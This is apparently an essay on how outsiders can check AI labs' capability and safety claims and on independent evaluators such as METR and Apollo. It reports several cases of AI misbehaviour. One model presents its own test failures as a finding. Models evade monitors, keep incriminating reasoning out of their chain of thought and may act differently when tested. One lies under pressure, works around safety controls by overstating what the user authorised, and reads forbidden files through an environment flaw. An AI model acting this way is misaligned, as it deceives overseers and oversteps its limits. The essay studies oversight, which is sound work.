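Outsiders can often check a claim about what a model can do as soon as it is on sale. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described the model as a leader in software engineering, among other fields. Epoch AI combined the results of many benchmarks and found that Astra led overall and in mathematics. But it scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The gap is small, and Epoch's overall score for Fable 5.1 later moved from 164 to 166, so a different set of benchmarks might have put Astra ahead.

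Benchmarks can also overstate how useful a model is. Epoch therefore gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements in the first round, but all of that work would still have needed revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

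Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, so a buyer could not have learned this from the index alone.

Epoch's staff were judging whether software could do their own jobs, which gave them a motive to grade strictly. They also dropped a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the average left out a success. Still, their results agree with Anthropic's judgment that its models can't yet replace its researchers, so labs don't always overstate what their models can do.

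Safety claims are harder to check than claims about what a model can do, because they usually rest on not finding a problem. One good proof shows that a model can do mathematics, but a model that has been harmless in every conversation so far may still do harm later. Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability are hard to check for the same reason. If experts try to design a weapon with a model's help and fail, the model may be incapable, it may have refused to help, or the experts may have asked the wrong questions. Anthropic tried to reduce this problem by giving its testers an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards, but even that version occasionally refused or performed poorly.

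Capability claims and safety claims need different treatment. The four premises give strong reason to doubt a claim that nobody outside the lab can test, especially one about a model it hasn't released, but only weak reason to doubt a claim that customers can test within days, because they would soon catch a false one.

### Two system cards from September 2026

The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still gave Anthropic's assessment that an earlier model, Fable 5, posed "very low" alignment risk. Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in August because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, though it added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Giving its own arguments less weight after a surprise was reasonable, and it went against the company's interest. But nobody will be able to score the new rating later, because "low" is not a probability.

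Some of Anthropic's decisions about individual tests are open to question. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people. Readers may wonder whether it would have been as critical of a low score, though it did question a reassuring result on another test, which involved designing DNA that evades safety screening. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses, and Anthropic warned that this might mean little because the scoring was unreliable.

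Anthropic also had to judge whether Mythos 5.1 was better at escaping notice. In LinuxArena, a test of covert tasks, it succeeded undetected 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% of the time with it. Mythos Preview had succeeded 15% of the time in both settings, against an older and weaker monitor. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly better at undermining its oversight than Mythos Preview. The stronger monitor makes the results hard to compare, but someone with less at stake might have emphasized the 22% more.

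OpenAI's card for Astra includes several results of zero. In one test, the company gave models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted an easier, off-limits target in the surrounding test system. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

Arithmetic supports the warning. If a model misbehaves in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 300 independent runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 clean runs can rule out a rate much above 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%, which would mean about 5,000 cases of misbehaviour in a million tasks. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests. If it can tell when someone is testing it, it may behave differently, and more runs won't reveal that.

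Another of OpenAI's results depends on how it measured misbehaviour. In a simulation of its staff's programming work, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than Sol. OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by reading each model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. If each model misbehaved 100 times, and OpenAI caught Sol 80 times but Astra only 38 times, Astra would receive about 53% fewer flags even though it behaved no better.

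This is probably not the whole explanation. In simulated workplaces, where OpenAI looked at outcomes such as unauthorised purchases, the share of bad outcomes fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with Astra. OpenAI's evidence that Astra could evade its monitors also came mainly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try. Still, the 53% figure is an uncertain measure of the improvement in the programming simulation.

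A system card can change after the public has formed an opinion of the model. Six days after publishing this card, OpenAI expanded its explanation of what its alignment tests could not show and removed a comparison chart to reduce confusion. Two weeks later it corrected Astra's scores on health questions because it had set up the tests wrongly. OpenAI deserves credit for making these changes and for listing them publicly, which lets readers see what it got wrong. But anyone who read the card only on launch day saw weaker caveats and some incorrect scores.

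### When an admission deserves trust

In the invented example, a lab's admission is strong evidence because labs rarely report a problem in a safe model. Such reports are less likely to be rare when the admission also makes the model sound powerful. In August 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities". The announcement invited scrutiny from regulators, but customers also learned from it that an exceptional model was coming. If labs made such statements about 10% of safe models instead of 1%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 40 to 4, and an admission would leave an even chance that the model was safe.

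Other admissions have no obvious sales value, such as OpenAI's statement that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and more willing to lie if it thought the lie would do little harm. In rare cases the model also worked around safety controls to finish a task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. OpenAI has also published accounts of its agents' misbehaviour. Readers can give reports like these much more weight than a general assurance that a model is safe.

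A lab's admission of a problem is evidence only of that problem. OpenAI's candour about monitoring doesn't prove its claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and a lab could disclose several small failures while leaving out a large one. Some disclosures are also weak evidence of a lab's honesty, because other people already knew about the problem. For example, an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach, so Anthropic could not count on keeping the incident secret.

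The number of failures a lab reports is a poor guide to whether its models are safer than other labs'. A lab that checks millions of its agents' actions will find more misbehaviour than one that checks a few thousand, even if its models behave better. Customers who choose the lab with the fewest reported failures may be rewarding the one that checked least carefully.

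## What independent evaluation corrects

An outside evaluator might be able to tell customers which lab is careful. Independent evaluation means testing by a body that the lab does not own, under stated terms of access, payment and publication. The terms matter because a lab can have a lot of control over an evaluator it does not own.

Suppose a lab invites an outside team to check whether its coding agents ever sabotage their work. If the lab pays the team, the team has a reason to please it, which can create a funding effect. If the lab also chooses the team, it can pick a lenient one, and this selection effect works even if the team is honest. A team that sees only the finished model will miss sabotage that happened during training. If the lab sets the questions, the team may accurately answer unimportant ones. If the lab can redact or delay the report, it can publish selectively, as companies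 did with their Chatbot Arena scores. If only the lab can act on the findings, a correct report may change nothing.

An evaluator can be independent in some of these six ways and not in others, so each needs checking separately.

### The arrangements of late 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It proposes "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the AI company with about the same access as employees.

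In October, Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them. Donations provide most of METR's funding, and it has never accepted money from AI companies, although it uses a lot of free computing credit from them.

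On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Six people from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within it. Sam Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements fall short of that pledge, and he seems to be right, because they give assessors only "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use.

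Government institutes in the United States and Britain also test models. Anthropic values their expertise in cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, which few private evaluators can match. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by 31 December.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Government institutes | White House auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
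| Who pays? | METR's donors | Varies; METR takes no company money | Taxpayers | The company |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI | The government, with the company's consent | The company |
| What access? | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, data and staff | Models and some safeguards, by agreement | Left open |
| Who sets the questions? | METR and Anthropic | Agreed topics, with some freedom inside them | Mostly the institutes, with a focus on national security | Left open |
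| Who can redact or delay? | Anthropic can redact within set categories | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays | The institute and the company | Left open |
| Who can act on a finding? | Anthropic | OpenAI | The company, unless the government steps in | The company and its board |

The promise to the White House is the weakest of the four. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies must hire their auditors by the end of December but have until the end of January to put minimum internal standards in place. The auditors may therefore begin with no rules and then receive rules written by the company they are auditing, whereas an accountant can check a firm's books against rules that somebody else wrote. Stan adds that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

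The bottom row of the table is a problem for every arrangement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) answers no, partly because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its examiners, an AI company can dismiss its evaluators, and the most they could do is tell the public.

### What happens when someone else pays the auditor

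Companies usually choose and pay their financial auditors too. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. The US has since barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit and created a public body to inspect auditors, but no such body inspects AI evaluators.

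Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture looks rather like Andersen's. In September, Anthropic chose Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that no customer uses Anthropic's coding product on a larger scale than Accenture does. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither source existed yet.

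A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that pooled funding could help a great deal. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues left about half of 473 factories to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

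Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, when about 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met a limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

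The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to the pool. The laboratory experiments on auditors and agents suggest that changing who pays may not be enough, since agents on a flat fee still favoured their clients. METR's position at Anthropic is only partly like the Gujarat system, because donors pay but Anthropic still picks the evaluator and nobody routinely repeats the measurements. Repeating them would also be harder than rechecking a chimney's emissions, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would resist human control.

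Credit ratings provide evidence about how payment alone affects an evaluator's judgment. Investors paid Standard & Poor's for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had already made that change. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying it, and its ratings rose to match once issuers paid. The increase appeared only where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as for bonds that brought in higher fees. The change in who paid was not randomly assigned, but the increase is hard to explain as a change in the bonds, since Moody's was rating them too.

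### The FrontierMath dispute

The research group Epoch AI had an undisclosed conflict of interest in 2024. That November it published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions.

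In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then a leader of Epoch, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. He said its contract had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was withholding some solutions so that it could check whether OpenAI had done so.

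None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, but this was a different version from the one OpenAI had tested, and the test used less computing power and a different selection of problems. Epoch published the lower score even though it embarrassed its funder. But for a month or more, people who thought FrontierMath was an independent test could not take OpenAI's funding into account. Naming the funder in November would have avoided most of that harm.

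### What evaluators have found

METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outsider can correct selective reporting. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level it treats as a danger sign. METR also read the private version of the report. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic added that the speed-up might well exceed two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but a reader would not have guessed how close that estimate was to two.

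In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the February edition of the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise it.

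Evaluators can also help with the shared denial that Bénabou described, since an evaluator without shares in the company has less to gain from explaining bad news away. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. An employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI and reported similar success in October. Newcomers might have found these weaknesses even if nobody inside the companies was in denial, but the companies benefited either way.

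Redaction limits how much of this reaches the public. METR's largest study so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), began in August, before Anthropic announced the new terms, and Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

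METR could at least tell readers that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of what it had seen but could not describe. If it had not been allowed to do this, readers could have mistaken the published evidence for the whole case. An earlier METR study of four companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, states that no important evidence was missing, apart from a few exceptions it marks. Readers therefore have reason to trust the earlier report more.

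Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also bars it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. This restriction protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company a say over information that only insiders have. After the October dismissals, some staff may be reluctant to talk at all.

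### Evaluators who share the lab's methods

An outside evaluator is much less useful against a mistake that the whole field makes, because evaluators generally learned the same techniques as the people they evaluate. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra works at METR, though she was writing for herself, so her warning about evaluation comes from an insider and goes against her employer's interest in seeming authoritative.

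The earlier example of 1,000 models, of which 200 were unsafe, shows how shared methods can make a second evaluation less useful. The lab gave a clean report to 120 of the unsafe models and the outside tester to 40. If their mistakes are unrelated, the tester will miss a fifth of the lab's 120, so 24 unsafe models will get two clean reports. But if both rely on a test that the same models can recognise and behave well on, all 40 that passed the tester's evaluation may also have passed the lab's. In that case, a customer who sees two clean reports should put the probability that the model is safe at 0.95, the same as with the tester's report alone.

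Adding more evaluators of the same kind doesn't solve this. METR also receives money from Britain's AI Security Institute, so even a private evaluator and a government one may not be entirely independent of each other. An evaluator who uses different methods would help more, such as one who examines a network's internal workings while others study its behaviour. OpenAI's choice of Goodfire is promising for that reason, although Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers.

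### Expertise, secrecy and careers

Labs can fairly object that outsiders know less. METR's assessment at Anthropic used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, while the company's researchers work on its models every day. METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has pointed out that evaluators need expertise suited to the system, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. But outsiders know less partly because they have less access. METR could see how close Anthropic's estimate was to two only because it had read the private report, so the objection is a better reason to give outsiders access than to ignore them.

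Companies have real security reasons to keep some evidence from the public. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers, and anyone who wants AI to advance more slowly should take that seriously. Evaluators are also vulnerable to theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they got no sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses. Even so, a company shouldn't decide alone what to withhold, because a redaction that protects a trade secret can also hide an embarrassment. A government institute could read the redacted parts and state whether they support the conclusion.

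Independent evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also admitted that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access. SE Gyges cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

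Money alone won't remove these pressures. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need a lab's fees, but no donor can give it access to an unreleased model. A rule requiring labs to admit evaluators they didn't choose would do more for METR's freedom to criticise than another large donation. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators and their independence.

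### Forecasts and joint studies by opponents

Some checks depend less on the evaluator's independence. If a lab records a forecast before a test, the result can count against the lab even when the evaluators are friendly to it. For example, before METR next spends three weeks attacking a lab's monitoring system, the lab's security staff could each write down the probability that METR will get past it undetected. If staff at five labs say 10% and METR succeeds at four of them, the staff were too confident, whatever the reason. These forecasts take little effort and can be checked quickly. They are much less useful for a catastrophe that may happen once or never, because nobody can build up a track record.

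Opponents can also design a study together. The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. Erez had found in her experiments that they do, and Latham had found that they don't. With Edwin Locke as referee, they planned new experiments and found that Latham had been explaining the goals to people while Erez had been giving them curt instructions, and that each had been right about their own version of the experiment (Latham, Erez and Locke, 1988, *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists*). A lab and a critic who disagree about what a model can do may similarly be giving it different instructions or tools.

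For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 22 people, half worried about AI risk and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Neither side moved much after long discussion. The participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

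So joint work settled a dispute about an experiment but barely narrowed one about the next 75 years. Safety claims about a particular model lie somewhere in between, and few people have tried joint studies of them. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying they compared notes because no single team can explore every useful way to test a model. As competitors, both had a motive to find flaws, but they build the same kind of network and test it in similar ways, so their rivalry was more commercial than theoretical. A stronger test would pair a lab with someone who thinks its methods can't work, and have them agree in advance on which result would prove the lab wrong.
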